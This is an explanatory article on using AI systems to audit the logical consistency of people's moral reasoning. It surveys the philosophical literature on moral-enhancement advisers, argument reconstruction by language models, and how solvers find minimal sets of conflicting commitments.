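# AI as a consistency checker and argument auditor for human moral reasoning

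## What an argument auditor does, and where the idea came from

An argument auditor is an AI system that looks for logical faults in a person's moral reasoning. It reports contradictory statements, steps that do not follow, and unstated premises. It does not supply moral conclusions. An artificial moral adviser has the wider job of recommending what to do or believe. Both ideas developed in a debate among philosophers about "moral enhancement", the attempt to make people morally better by technical means.

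Suppose a person accepts these six statements:

- (A) It is wrong to pay for serious animal suffering for the sake of a minor pleasure.
- (B) Buying factory-farmed meat pays for serious animal suffering.
- (C) People who buy it do so for the sake of a minor pleasure.
- (D) Buying factory-farmed meat is not wrong.
- (E) Buying a bullfight ticket is not wrong.
- (F) Buying a bullfight ticket pays for serious animal suffering for the sake of a minor pleasure.

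She could hold all six for years without discomfort, because A and D tend to come up in different conversations. An auditor would report only two conflicts. A, B, C and D cannot all be true, since the first three together imply that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong and D denies it. A, E and F cannot all be true either. She could resolve both conflicts by giving up A, or by giving up D and E, and the auditor would not recommend one over the other.

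An adviser given the same six statements might tell her to stop buying the meat and skip the bullfight. That advice follows from A, B, C and F, but D and E, which she also accepts, imply that she may carry on as before. To recommend anything, the adviser has to treat some of her statements as settled and others as mistaken, a choice that an auditor leaves to her.

Each of the six is a commitment, meaning a general or particular statement that a person accepts or is bound to by what she accepts. She has at least one more that she never wrote down, because A, B and C bind her to the claim that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong, even if she has never thought so.

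### The terms

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. "Everything in this shop is stolen; this lamp is in this shop; so this lamp is stolen" is valid even if nothing in the shop is stolen. Finding out whether the premises are true usually takes evidence beyond logic, such as the shop's receipts. B likewise needs evidence, because it is a claim about farms. If an inspection showed that the farms caused no serious suffering, the argument from A, B and C would still be valid, but she would have lost her reason to believe its conclusion.

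Commitments are inconsistent when they cannot all be true, as with "nobody should ever break a promise" and "Tom was right to break his promise to his landlord". At least one of these must be false, but we can't tell which from logic alone.

A hidden premise is an unstated claim that an argument needs to be valid. Suppose someone argues that there is nothing wrong with eating oysters because they have no brain. Her argument needs a premise something like "there is never anything wrong with eating an animal that has no brain". Once she sees that premise written down, she may find that she doesn't believe it, for instance because she objects to eating oysters taken from an over-fished reef.

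So logic can show a person that she must give up at least one of her beliefs, but not which one. To decide that, moral philosophers mostly use reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described the basic method in the 1950s, for rules of inference. If a rule licenses an inference that we cannot accept, we change the rule, and if an inference breaks a rule that we will not change, we drop the inference. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* presents it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree. Rawls wanted to start only from "considered" judgments, those that a person makes when she is calm and reasonably well informed and has nothing to gain, so D might not qualify if she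 owns a pig farm.

The equilibrium is narrow when she mostly keeps her starting judgments and fits a principle to them. For example, she could add an exception for established customs to A and keep both D and E. The equilibrium is wide when she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as an account of how much one buyer is responsible for what a supply chain does. In the wide version, D and E are as open to revision as her other beliefs, and she may well reach a conclusion she did not expect.

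Some philosophers would screen out logically inconsistent judgments before the process begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proponents of the method largely refuse to do this, because they think the process itself should settle what counts as justification or even as consistency. But an auditor needs some standard of inconsistency before it can flag anything in a person's reasoning as faulty.

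### From decision assistant to Socratic questioner

Seville and Field made an early proposal in *What Can AI Do for Ethics?* (2011), a chapter that dates back to 2000. They complained that ethical theories are out of reach for an ordinary person who wants to know whether she, in her circumstances and with her values, ought to eat veal. They asked whether an "Ethical Decision Assistant" for everyone could run on a minimal set of principles, without adopting an ethical theory or religious code and without excluding users who hold one. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, describe its aim as getting people to reconsider their values in light of consistency and the consequences of their actions. Checking consistency is an auditor's work. The focus on consequences is harder to call minimal, since someone who thinks duties outrank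 consequences could fairly ask why consequences are considered separately.

Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed a system much closer to an adviser, which would monitor people, prompt them and advise them on the right course of action. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes the procedure at length. The user gives each value on a list (benevolence, legality, environmental protection and so on) a weight between 0 and 1. The system scores how far each option open to her upholds or compromises each value, on a scale from 1 to −1. It then multiplies each score by the weight she gave that value and suggests the best option.

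On the simplest reading, the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. In an invented example, our person gives "non-malevolence (not harming others)" a weight of 1 and family relationships 0.5, and she is choosing between a factory-farmed roast and a bean stew for a family lunch. The roast scores −0.8 on non-malevolence and 0.8 on family, which comes to −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4. The stew scores 0.5 and −0.4, which comes to 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the system recommends the stew. These scores count cattle among the "others". If cattle are not counted, both options score 0 on non-malevolence, the totals become 0.4 and −0.2, and the system recommends the roast. Savulescu and Maslen's sample list, which they call non-exhaustive, does not name animals, so in practice whoever writes the scoring rule may determine which meal the system recommends.

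Klincewicz raised a different worry. He imagines John, a racist who sees a police officer abusing a Chinese man and does not report it. John can give justice and benevolence the maximum weight and still ignore the system's advice, because he thinks Chinese people don't count. Klincewicz concluded that the machine should argue with its users from moral theories such as Kantianism or utilitarianism, which would make it more of an adviser. John's case is also difficult for an auditor, because if his principles really do make an exception for Chinese people, and nothing else he accepts rules it out, his view contains no contradiction to find.

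*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes the best-known adviser. The paper starts from Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, can hold them in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise normal. The software would approximate this judge while working from the user's own principles, so its advice would take the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do x". For a user who cares about animals, it would find a restaurant that serves no meat from intensive farms. Moral experts would build in some basic filters, for example to stop it from advising anyone to kill or steal, and could prepare whole versions for particular outlooks, such as a Catholic one.

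Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser is consistent in the sense that it gives the same advice whenever the criteria and circumstances are the same. This kind of consistency doesn't show whether the user's criteria fit together, which is what an auditor checks. For our person, the advice depends on where the system gets her criteria. If she enters A as a principle, it will steer her away from the steakhouse. If it infers her principles from her answers about cases, which they also suggest it could do, it will learn D and E and have no reason to object.

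Lara and Deckers raise two objections to both of these designs. The first is that the user is too passive. After choosing her values, she only accepts or rejects a result and never has to understand how her values led to it, so if the machine broke down she might decide no better than before. The second is that the designs do little to make her question those values. Lara and Deckers report no experiment testing these predictions, but they point out that Savulescu and Maslen had already conceded that such a machine might encourage deference more than reflection.

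Giubilini and Savulescu partly answer this. Their adviser will sometimes give advice that the user finds hard to accept, such as telling a committed utilitarian to give most of her income to charity. That should push her to revise her principles or her judgments, or to settle for a weaker version (say, a third of her income instead of half), and so move her towards reflective equilibrium. This seems right but incomplete, because the surprising advice does not by itself show her which of her commitments produced it. She still has to find the four statements that clash, which an auditor would do for her.

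In Lara and Deckers's own proposal, the person answers first and has the last word, and in between the system questions her as Socrates would. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) named the design SocrAI. He claims it would be neutral because it would be programmed with general guidelines for good reasoning rather than substantive moral principles. He also added virtual-reality scenes that would let the user see a situation from someone else's position. For the conversation, he looked to IBM's Project Debater and GPT-3, but he worried that talking to a virtual assistant was still slow and clumsy, a concern that quickly became outdated.

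O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, later sorted these assistants by what they do. Some give advice, and others facilitate, which means helping a person exercise a capacity while she deliberates. Finding apparent conflicts within someone's moral beliefs is part of what they call the "moral psychologist" function. Their example is Flora, who is in a restaurant, unsure whether to order beef, chicken, salmon or quinoa. She doesn't know whether fish feel pain and hasn't made up her mind about much else. An auditor could do very little for Flora, because it can only work on commitments a person already has.

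### Which functions belong to an auditor

Lara and Deckers list six functions for their assistant, and an auditor needs only a part of them.

The first is empirical support, where the system draws on large bodies of data to point out that a judgment rests on a false factual premise. For B, this might be the most useful thing anyone could tell our person. But a false premise is not a logical fault, so the auditor can only note that B is a factual claim and that the conflict with D depends on it.

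The second, conceptual clarity, is partly the auditor's job. When the user thinks about A, "serious suffering" may mean months of confinement, while in F it may mean twenty minutes in a ring. If so, A, E and F only appear to conflict, and an auditor that doesn't check how she is using the phrase will report a contradiction that isn't there. Lara and Deckers go further and would draw on ethics experts for concepts with built-in moral content, such as death, guilt and person. Telling a user that "person" has several meanings is harmless, but choosing one for her could settle much of the abortion debate.

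The third function, argumentative logic, is the auditor's core. The system shows the user where her argument fails, either by formalising it (translating it into a logical language) or by matching it to a catalogue of known fallacies. An auditor could ask two of Lara and Deckers's sample questions, "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" and "Are you aware that this deduction/induction/analogy… is not valid?" It would have to be careful with the second, because inductions and analogies are not meant to be valid in the strict sense.

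Under this heading, Lara and Deckers also want the system to press the user for one ultimate value that makes sense of all her judgments, which does not look like a matter of logic. Their example is a person who defends one action because it serves everyone's happiness and another because it shows respect for someone, regardless of its effect on everyone's happiness. They call such reasons irreconcilable and would have the system ask for a "meta-criterion". Yet the two judgments can both be true. Plenty of moral philosophers think there are several basic values with no master value above them, and a system that treats their view as a fault takes a side in moral theory.

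The remaining three functions fall outside the auditor's role. Under ethical plausibility, the system informs the user about the main theoretical positions and alerts her when she departs from common sense or the law ("Do you know that this is not a common value?"). An unpopular view can be consistent, and such an alert pushes the user towards the majority view. Under personal limitations, the system warns her that she has slept badly or that the room is too hot. This has some use for reflective equilibrium, since Rawls's considered judgments need decent conditions, but those conditions don't affect whether two given judgments contradict each other. The third function, advice on carrying out a decision, begins only after she has made one.

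Elsewhere in their paper, Lara and Deckers make a point that is more relevant to the auditor than any of these. They argue that "it is good to be consistent" is not itself a truth of logic, and that someone who rejects it makes no logical error. They use this to argue that computers cannot be moral agents, but it also means that an auditor's flag combines a logical claim, that A, B, C and D cannot all be true, with a widely shared value judgment, that she ought to do something about it.

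*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), which evaluates language models as moral assistants, objects that Lara and Deckers never specify what patterns of reasoning their assistant should follow. These are hard to specify for an assistant with six functions, but an auditor's narrower role has a fairly clear starting point in valid inference and consistency among commitments.

### The order of the work

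Researchers are now testing parts of this idea. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared personas for language models acting as moral assistants. The Socratic persona scored well on one measure but unevenly across functions. The paper recommends a "Virtue Exemplar" as the default and the Socratic persona when a user asks to explore her values. One reason is the risk of emotional disconnection, which is a serious drawback for someone who wants a companion in moral difficulty but a much smaller one for someone who wants her reasoning checked.

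*Critical Inker* (2026), a writing tool that is not specific to ethics, comes closer to an auditor. It splits an essay into claims and evidence, and evaluates how well each piece of evidence supports its claim. Then it identifies the invalid steps and ranks them by how critical they are. Finally, it gives the writer questions that lead her to a flaw without naming it.

An auditor of moral views needs more steps. It first has to write the view down, including any hidden premises, because people do not present their views as statements labelled A to F. Next it tests the inferences and searches the commitments for contradictions. Its findings depend on what counts as an inconsistency, and a moral view can conflict with itself in looser ways than A conflicts with E and F. A person's full set of moral views will probably contain more faults than she wants to hear about, so the auditor has to decide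 which ones to raise. It can then set out her options, and she has to decide what to give up.

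## Writing down the argument and supplying its hidden premises

Argument reconstruction means turning what someone said into a numbered list of premises and conclusions. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as extracting every explicit and implicit premise and arranging them so that together they imply the conclusion. An auditor has to do this before it can check anything, and how it reconstructs the argument affects which contradictions it finds.

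Suppose the person who accepts statements A to F is talking about coats and says, "Fur is wrong because animals are killed for it. My brother says it's no worse than eating meat, and if he's right I'd have to give up burgers. But I don't think he is."

### From speech to a list

Her first sentence contains two claims, that animals are killed for fur and that fur is wrong, and "because" marks the first as her reason for the second. When someone gives several reasons, the auditor also has to work out whether they depend on each other. In "Fur is wrong because mink can suffer and fur farms make them suffer," the two premises support the conclusion only when combined. In "Fur is wrong because it's cruel and it's vulgar," the reasons are separate, so she could drop the one about vulgarity without weakening the other.

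Next, the auditor has to separate what she asserted from what she only mentioned. "Fur is no worse than eating meat" is her brother's claim. If the auditor lists it as hers, it will wrongly report that she contradicts herself in her last sentence. She also hasn't said that she must give up burgers, only that she would have to if her brother were right. Her last sentence could mean that fur really is worse than meat, or only that her brother hasn't convinced her, in which case she has made no claim about how the two compare.

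Some of her words also need fixing. Fur is a material, so "fur is wrong" must be short for something about farming it, buying it or wearing it, and these come apart in the case of a grandmother's old coat. "Killed for it" could mean killed in order to get the fur, or killed somewhere along the way. In the looser sense, animals are killed for bread too, because combine harvesters kill mice. Say she explains that she meant buying new fur, and killing animals to get it. The list then starts like this:

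1. Animals are killed for fur.
2. So buying fur is wrong.
3. If buying fur is no worse than buying meat, she ought to give up burgers.

### Three ways to fill the gap

The step from 1 to 2 is not valid as it stands. An auditor could fill the gap with any of these hidden premises:

- **Fur-only:** If animals are killed for fur, buying fur is wrong.
- **Blanket:** Buying anything that animals are killed for is wrong.
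- **Luxury:** Buying a luxury that animals are killed for is wrong.

The fur-only premise makes the argument valid, but it only restates the inference as a premise and commits her to nothing about meat. A similar premise would make "the moon is full, so buying fur is wrong" valid too. Ryu and colleagues use a general version ("If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true") to put inductions and analogies into valid form.

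The blanket premise commits her to the view that buying any burger is wrong, including a factory-farmed one, because animals are killed for burgers. That view contradicts D. She would also have to object to a vaccine if researchers killed mice to develop it.

The argument is valid only if the luxury premise is combined with a second premise, "fur is a luxury". The luxury premise applies to meat only if meat is a luxury too. If a luxury is something expensive that nobody needs, a cheap burger probably isn't one. But she also accepts C, that people buy factory-farmed meat for a minor pleasure. If that is enough to make something a luxury, then the burger is one, and she has contradicted D after all.

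So an auditor could take the same nine-word sentence and report a contradiction about meat, no contradiction, or a contradiction that depends on a definition she has never given. Any such contradiction would add to the conflict over D that she already has because of A, B and C. The wording of the supplied premise would also affect how many ways she could resolve the new contradiction.

### Charity

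Interpreters usually follow the principle of charity, preferring the reading on which the speaker makes the most sense. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, take the principle from Donald Davidson, who held that we understand others best when we interpret them "in a way that optimizes agreement". The agreement is between the speaker and the interpreter, so in practice interpreters supply the premise that they themselves find most plausible. A vegan philosopher could supply the blanket premise in good faith, believing it to be true, while a butcher would look for a narrower one. A language model's judgments of plausibility come from its training, and its user can't easily tell which way they lean.

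Charitable interpretation also interferes with auditing. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller assume that an argument's conclusion follows from its premises and discard readings on which it doesn't. They also try to avoid inconsistent readings. That makes sense for someone trying to understand a difficult philosopher, but an auditor that fully followed the same policy would reject the blanket premise because she eats burgers, and would miss any contradiction that a more charitable reading could remove.

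The same thing happens with invalid arguments. Suppose she had said, "If fur is wrong, decent countries ban it. Decent countries do ban it. So fur is wrong." This is a formal fallacy called affirming the consequent. A charitable interpreter could make the argument valid by adding "whatever decent countries ban is wrong," but that would move the fault into a premise she may not believe. Ryu and colleagues therefore have a model look for fallacies before it reconstructs anything, and they leave arguments with formal fallacies invalid. The model still has to judge which arguments can't be repaired.

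As a compromise, the auditor could choose the missing premise without looking at her other commitments, and only then check it against them. This would prevent contradictions from being hidden by charitable interpretation. But it would also ignore good evidence, since her happily eating burgers is a reason to doubt that she ever believed the blanket premise.

### Loaded words

An auditor can introduce a moral view when it interprets a word, as well as when it supplies a missing premise. Take the argument "It is wrong to kill an innocent person; a foetus is an innocent person; so it is wrong to kill a foetus." If "person" means a living human organism in both premises, the argument is valid, but many people will reject the first premise. If it means a being with some sort of mental life in both, many of those people will accept the first premise but reject the second. If the meaning shifts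 between the premises, the argument is invalid. An auditor that uses a single symbol for "person" throughout rules out this shift without telling anyone.

"Innocent" can mean having done nothing wrong, or posing no threat. A sleepwalker who attacks someone with a knife is innocent only in the first sense, so the choice of meaning matters for anybody with views on self-defence. "Killing" may or may not include switching off a ventilator. If a doctor says "letting die" and the auditor writes "killing", the change may create a contradiction with her belief that killing patients is always wrong.

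Fuenmayor and Benzmüller would record such decisions as "meaning postulates", Rudolf Carnap's term for statements that fix how words relate to each other. Their example is "No mammals live in water". Someone can adopt it as a rule about the word "mammal", but then whales no longer count as mammals. Writing the rule down lets the person object to it, but doesn't make it neutral.

### Trying readings until one works

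Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call their method computational hermeneutics, after the philosophical study of interpretation. A person writes a rough first translation of an argument into logic, and a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs) checks whether the conclusion follows and whether the premises are consistent. If the conclusion doesn't follow, the program may find a counterexample, an imagined situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. The person then adds a missing premise, changes a definition or rewrites a sentence, and tries again. Because their reading of each sentence depends on their reading of the others, they may have to revisit sentences that seemed settled.

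They tried this on an argument for the existence of God by the philosopher E. J. Lowe, in seven series of attempts. After the first series, some of the intermediate conclusions followed from the premises, but the main conclusion did not. After the second, the argument was valid. They spent five more series simplifying it and looking for a version that was also philosophically attractive, and switched to a weaker logic of necessity and possibility along the way. So checking validity ruled out some readings early on, but people made most of the choices between readings using their own judgment.

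They use two criteria from the logicians Peregrin and Svoboda to compare readings that pass the logical tests. A good reading should not make bad arguments valid, and should make as many good arguments valid as possible. They also want a reading to preserve the argument's role in a debate, such as objecting to another argument.

Even applied loosely, these criteria help choose between the premises in the fur example. The blanket premise makes "researchers killed mice to develop this vaccine, so buying it is wrong" a valid argument, and if she thinks that is a terrible argument, the blanket premise is probably not hers. The luxury premise explains more than the fur-only premise because it also accounts for what is wrong with ivory trinkets. The fur-only premise would also mean that her brother's remark about meat is no objection to her argument, yet she plainly treats it as one she has to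 answer.

But the criteria depend on which arguments seem intuitively good. She and her brother disagree about whether "animals are killed for burgers, so buying burgers is wrong" is a good argument that the reading should capture or a bad one that it should exclude. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the computer as an "(arguably unbiased) arbiter" of whether arguments are correct, which seems fair as long as someone has already settled the reading.

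### A language model does the reading

In 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote that it still took human ingenuity to produce the first rough translation and to come up with missing premises and better readings. Language models can now attempt both steps. *Critical Inker* does part of this work in ordinary English with a chain of four prompts.

Under the extraction prompt, the model must find an essay's main claim and quote each reason for it exactly, with one claim per quotation. It must also mark which reasons support a claim only in combination, and keep tracing reasons until it reaches claims that the writer doesn't support. The exact quotations help an auditor by keeping the writer's words separate from the model's.

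The validity prompt then has the model check one link at a time. The model must assume that the evidence is true, reason step by step, and mark the link as strictly valid or invalid. It also fills in a "requirements" field, which states what the evidence would need in order to be logically valid. "Fur is wrong because animals are killed for it" should fail a strict test, so the model would have to supply a missing premise in that field. The prompt asks for "short, simple and actionable language" but doesn't specify how general the requirement should be, so any of the three fur premises would fit.

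The last two prompts rank the flaws and run the chatbot that questions the writer about them. The chatbot has to respect the "requirements", so if the model had written the blanket premise in them, the writer might get friendly questions about burgers without ever seeing the premise behind them. This may be fine for teaching people to write, but an auditor is supposed to make hidden premises visible.

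On 100 essays, the tool's map of which reasons support which claims overlapped 91.2% with human annotations, and the tool found the main claim about 90% of the time. On 100 sentence pairs adapted from a standard inference dataset, it judged validity correctly 87% of the time. These pairs are much simpler than a moral argument, and neither test covered the "requirements" field.

In a pilot user study, seven people recruited online each wrote a short essay on a topic of their choice. Three then saw their errors highlighted with explanations, and four talked to the Socratic chatbot. One of the four said the chatbot "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me", and one complained that it had asked about something the next few sentences already answered. One person who saw the highlighted errors found that version "quite complex". The study reports interview comments but no measure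 of whether anyone's reasoning improved, so it mainly suggests that people can tolerate the tool.

### How well models reconstruct arguments

Ryu and colleagues tested reconstruction itself. Their engine, called GAAR, has a language model write the premises and translate them into logic, and a program checks that the conclusion follows. A model then judges whether the result is faithful to the original, meaning that it is accurate, complete and free of padding. If the reconstruction fails, the model tries again. They compared this with simply asking models for a reconstruction:

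| System | Valid reconstructions | Judged more faithful than GAAR's (ties excluded) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.8% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.2, no extended reasoning | 51.7% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, maximum reasoning | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| GAAR, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | – |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the engine retries until the argument is valid. The best models scored almost as high as the engine on faithfulness. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model inside the engine, also judged faithfulness. A human expert agreed with 89.5% of a sample of its verdicts and with 207 of 209 translations into logic, but a check by one expert can't show how often two experts would disagree about what a speaker meant.

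They then used the engine to build Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 arguments with reconstructions. The average argument has about eight premises, about 41% of them implicit. The share is 52% for arguments from the 2010 edition of a debaters' handbook, so the writers left out about half of the premises an auditor would check. It is 38% for arguments by GPT-5 models.

One of their worked examples has the same structure as the fur case. The argument is that we allow contraception, abortion is no different because it also prevents the development of a potential human being, and so we should allow abortion. Before reconstructing it, the model labelled it a "false equivalence". The disagreement is over whether the two are equivalent, so the label already assumed one side's position on abortion.

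The engine's first attempt filled the gap with a general premise, roughly that practices which prevent the development of a potential human being should be treated alike. The judge rejected it as too general, because it would also cover abstinence. The judge also objected that the conclusion, "We allow abortion", described what we do, while the original argument was about what we should do. The version that passed includes only the premises that contraception and abortion are relevantly similar if both prevent that development, and that if they are similar and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion. This is close to a fur-only premise, in that it stays near the original words but doesn't cover any third practice. An auditor could therefore hardly use it to find a conflict with the rest of someone's views.

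The engine also deletes any premise the proof doesn't need, and in this example it dropped a remark about the morning-after pill. An auditor should keep such remarks, because a premise that one argument doesn't need may contradict something the person says in another.

In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) studied enthymemes, which are arguments with a part left unstated. They had the model DeepSeek v3.2 write one, two or three steps linking a premise to a claim, automatically translated each argument into logic, and tested whether the claim followed. On 250 arguments from a dataset of everyday debates, the claim followed in 28% of cases with no added premise, 29% with the dataset's own hidden premise, and 56% with three generated steps.

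People accept the dataset's own premises, but adding them barely helped the program, which suggests that a premise a reader would accept is often not enough for a formal proof. The 28% is also odd, because an argument with a missing premise shouldn't go through without it. This probably happens because the program treats similar phrases as equivalent, so that a tiger walking counts as a tiger moving. In ethics, such a program might well treat "killing" and "murdering" as the same thing. The model also produced chains leading from the same premise away from the claim when the method required them, so a model's ability to connect a premise to a conclusion is weak evidence that the speaker made that connection.

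### Asking instead of filling

An auditor could also ask about a missing premise instead of supplying it. Researchers call questions that probe an argument's assumptions "critical questions". For the argument about fur, one might be "Is it wrong to kill animals for anything at all, or is there something special about fur?"

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected 220 passages from real debates and nearly 5,000 questions about them. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question as useful, unhelpful or invalid. Even after three rounds of work on the guidelines, two annotators reached only moderate agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When language models applied the same labels directly, their agreement with humans was never above 0.1. Passages from *Moral Maze*, a radio programme about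 moral questions, had the largest share of invalid questions, 26% against 16% overall, though there were only 25 such passages.

The winning entry in a 2025 competition on the same data had a similar weakness. Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, used one model to write eight questions and another to pick the best three. Their best submission scored 67.6 out of 100 after humans checked the questions. In their own tests, 59.3% of the picks were useful, compared with 55.9% for random picks and 93.5% for a perfect selector. The models were small and are now old, so the exact numbers will have dated, but they were clearly better at writing good questions than at recognising them.

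The questions used to test an argument can also contain assumptions. In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Castagna, Mumford and colleagues (2022), Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli analyses the claim that access to legal abortion improves women's health and safety. She has to supply the unstated conclusion, that pregnant people should have the right to choose abortion, before she can classify the claim as an argument from positive consequences and look up the standard questions for that type. Those questions cover how likely the consequences are, what the evidence is, and whether there are also bad consequences. None of them covers whether consequences are what matters here, which many people on either side would want to discuss first.

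### Letting the person confirm

The auditor can show the person each reconstruction and let her accept, reject or rewrite it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller mention a "Socratic" version of their system that would present arguments to users for endorsement or rejection. This would catch the crudest mistakes. She would strike out her brother's claim at once, and probably the blanket premise as well.

Asking her to confirm hidden premises works less well when she has no settled view. If the auditor asks whether it is wrong to buy luxuries that animals are killed for, she may agree because it sounds decent, even though she had never thought about it before. The auditor should at least record that she said "fur is wrong" unprompted and only agreed to the luxury premise when asked. She also can't choose a premise that the auditor didn't think of. If a typical argument has three hidden premises, fifty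 arguments would need about 150 confirmations, and most people would stop reading them long before the end. Even if she reads carefully, she may confirm a sentence about "persons" that means one thing to her and another in the formal logic.

If the auditor shows her what each premise implies about meat before she chooses, she can pick whichever one lets her keep eating burgers, and someone who always picks premises as narrow as the fur-only one will never contradict herself. If it doesn't show her, she may accept a principle she would have refused had she known what it implied. Showing her seems fairer, but the auditor will then find fewer contradictions.

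## Testing inferences and searching for contradictions

Once the person has confirmed the list, the auditor has to check whether her conclusions follow from her reasons and whether her commitments contradict each other. For a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, these are nearly the same task. To test an argument, it adds the denial of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the premises can't all be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is valid. A to D already have this form, because A, B and C imply a conclusion that D denies.

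### From A to D, line by line

The auditor first translates the statements into symbols. Let m stand for buying factory-farmed meat. S(x) means that x pays for serious animal suffering, P(x) that people do x for a minor pleasure, and W(x) that x is wrong. The sign ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", → means "if… then" and ¬ means "not".

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀x ((S(x) ∧ P(x)) → W(x)) | A |
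| 2 | S(m) | B |
| 3 | P(m) | C |
| 4 | ¬W(m) | D |
| 5 | (S(m) ∧ P(m)) → W(m) | Line 1, applied to m |
| 6 | S(m) ∧ P(m) | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 7 | W(m) | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | W(m) ∧ ¬W(m) | Lines 7 and 4 |

Anyone who accepts lines 1 to 4 must also accept line 8, which can't be true. A program can check every step without using the meaning of "meat".

Someone still had to choose the formulas. The table treats buying factory-farmed meat as a single kind of act. The auditor could instead treat each purchase separately, so that B becomes "every purchase of factory-farmed meat pays for serious animal suffering" and D becomes "no purchase of factory-farmed meat is wrong". Under this translation, A, B, C and D are consistent, because they are all true in a world where nobody buys factory-farmed meat. To restore the contradiction, the auditor has to add the hidden premise that somebody buys it,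 which nobody would dispute.

C is also harder to accept when it applies to every purchase, since it now covers a man who buys cheap mince because he can't afford any other protein. If she weakens C to "most purchases", the argument only shows that most purchases are wrong. That contradicts D if D means no purchase is wrong, but not if D means some purchases are fine. Both translations treat wrongness as an ordinary property, which works here, although logicians disagree about how to handle obligation in harder cases.

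### Why checking pairs fails

An obvious way to look for contradictions is to compare statements two at a time. Lara and Deckers's sample question about contradictory assertions has this form.

The six statements make 15 pairs, and no pair is contradictory. For example, A and D can both be true if factory farms are kinder than she thinks, and E and F can both be true if there is nothing wrong with paying for suffering for the sake of a minor pleasure. An auditor that checked only pairs would therefore find no inconsistency in her views.

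The conflicts are in {A, B, C, D} and {A, E, F}. Each is a minimal conflict set, meaning that it is inconsistent but removing any one member makes it consistent. Without C, for example, A, B and D are all true if people buy the meat to stay alive. Without F, A and E are both true if the bull doesn't suffer.

Minimality matters because 11 of the 64 possible selections from the six statements are inconsistent, but only two of them are minimal. The other nine add unrelated statements to one of those two or combine both. For instance, {A, B, E, F} is inconsistent, but B is about farms and has nothing to do with the contradiction. An auditor that reported all 11 would waste her time and might lead her to give up B for no reason.

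Checking every group of three statements would find the contradiction in the bullfight example but miss the one in the meat example. Any fixed group size can miss contradictions, because someone who accepts an argument's eight premises but denies its conclusion may hold nine statements that conflict only when taken together.

### Finding the sets without trying them all

Trying all 64 selections is easy, but twenty commitments have over a million selections, and fifty have over a quadrillion. Solvers avoid most of this work because one check can settle many selections. An inconsistent selection stays inconsistent whatever else she believes, and every part of a consistent selection is also consistent.

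A solver could start with all six statements, A to F, which are inconsistent together, and try removing them one at a time. Removing A makes the rest consistent, so the solver puts A back. Removing B, then C, then D still leaves a conflict, so those three stay out. Removing either E or F makes the remaining statements consistent, so both stay, and the solver is left with the conflicting set {A, E, F}.

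Any other minimal conflict set must lack at least one of those three statements. An earlier check showed that everything except A is consistent, so the solver leaves out E instead. The remaining five statements conflict, and removing them one at a time as before eliminates F and leaves {A, B, C, D}. Any further conflict set must lack at least one statement from each of the two sets found so far. Only three of the largest candidates are still unchecked, and all three are consistent, so the search ends. It took 15 checks, as many as the pairwise method, which found no conflicts.

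A proof can speed this up because it shows which statements it used. E and F don't appear in the table above, so a solver that had found that proof could drop both immediately.

Automated checking has limits. A view with 20 commitments could in principle contain 184,756 minimal conflict sets, although a real person's view presumably has far fewer. Each check is a search for a proof, and in logics with "every" and "some", no method can always determine that no proof exists. A prover that times out after ten seconds hasn't shown that a view is consistent. Sometimes a second program, called a model finder, can show consistency by describing a situation in which all the statements are true, such as the world without meat buyers.

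### What provers have found in philosophy

The best-known result of this kind concerns Kurt Gödel's ontological argument, which derives the necessary existence of a God-like being from its possibility. Gödel's notes for the argument have circulated since the early 1970s. According to Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, nobody noticed the inconsistency in the axioms until the theorem prover Leo-II detected it automatically in 2013.

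The contradiction came from Gödel's definition of an essence of a thing as a property that implies every property the thing has. His wording didn't require the thing to have the essence itself. An impossible property, such as being different from oneself, implies every property, so it counted as an essence of everything. Gödel also held that a thing exists necessarily only if each of its essences must have an instance, and an impossible property can't have one. So nothing could exist necessarily, yet his other axioms imply that something could.

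The logician Dana Scott had added the missing requirement while transcribing the notes, and *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) reports that his small change kept the axioms consistent. This may be partly why nobody had spotted the fault in the original. Finding it was still a striking success for the method, since the axioms fit on a page and experts had been reading them for about forty years.

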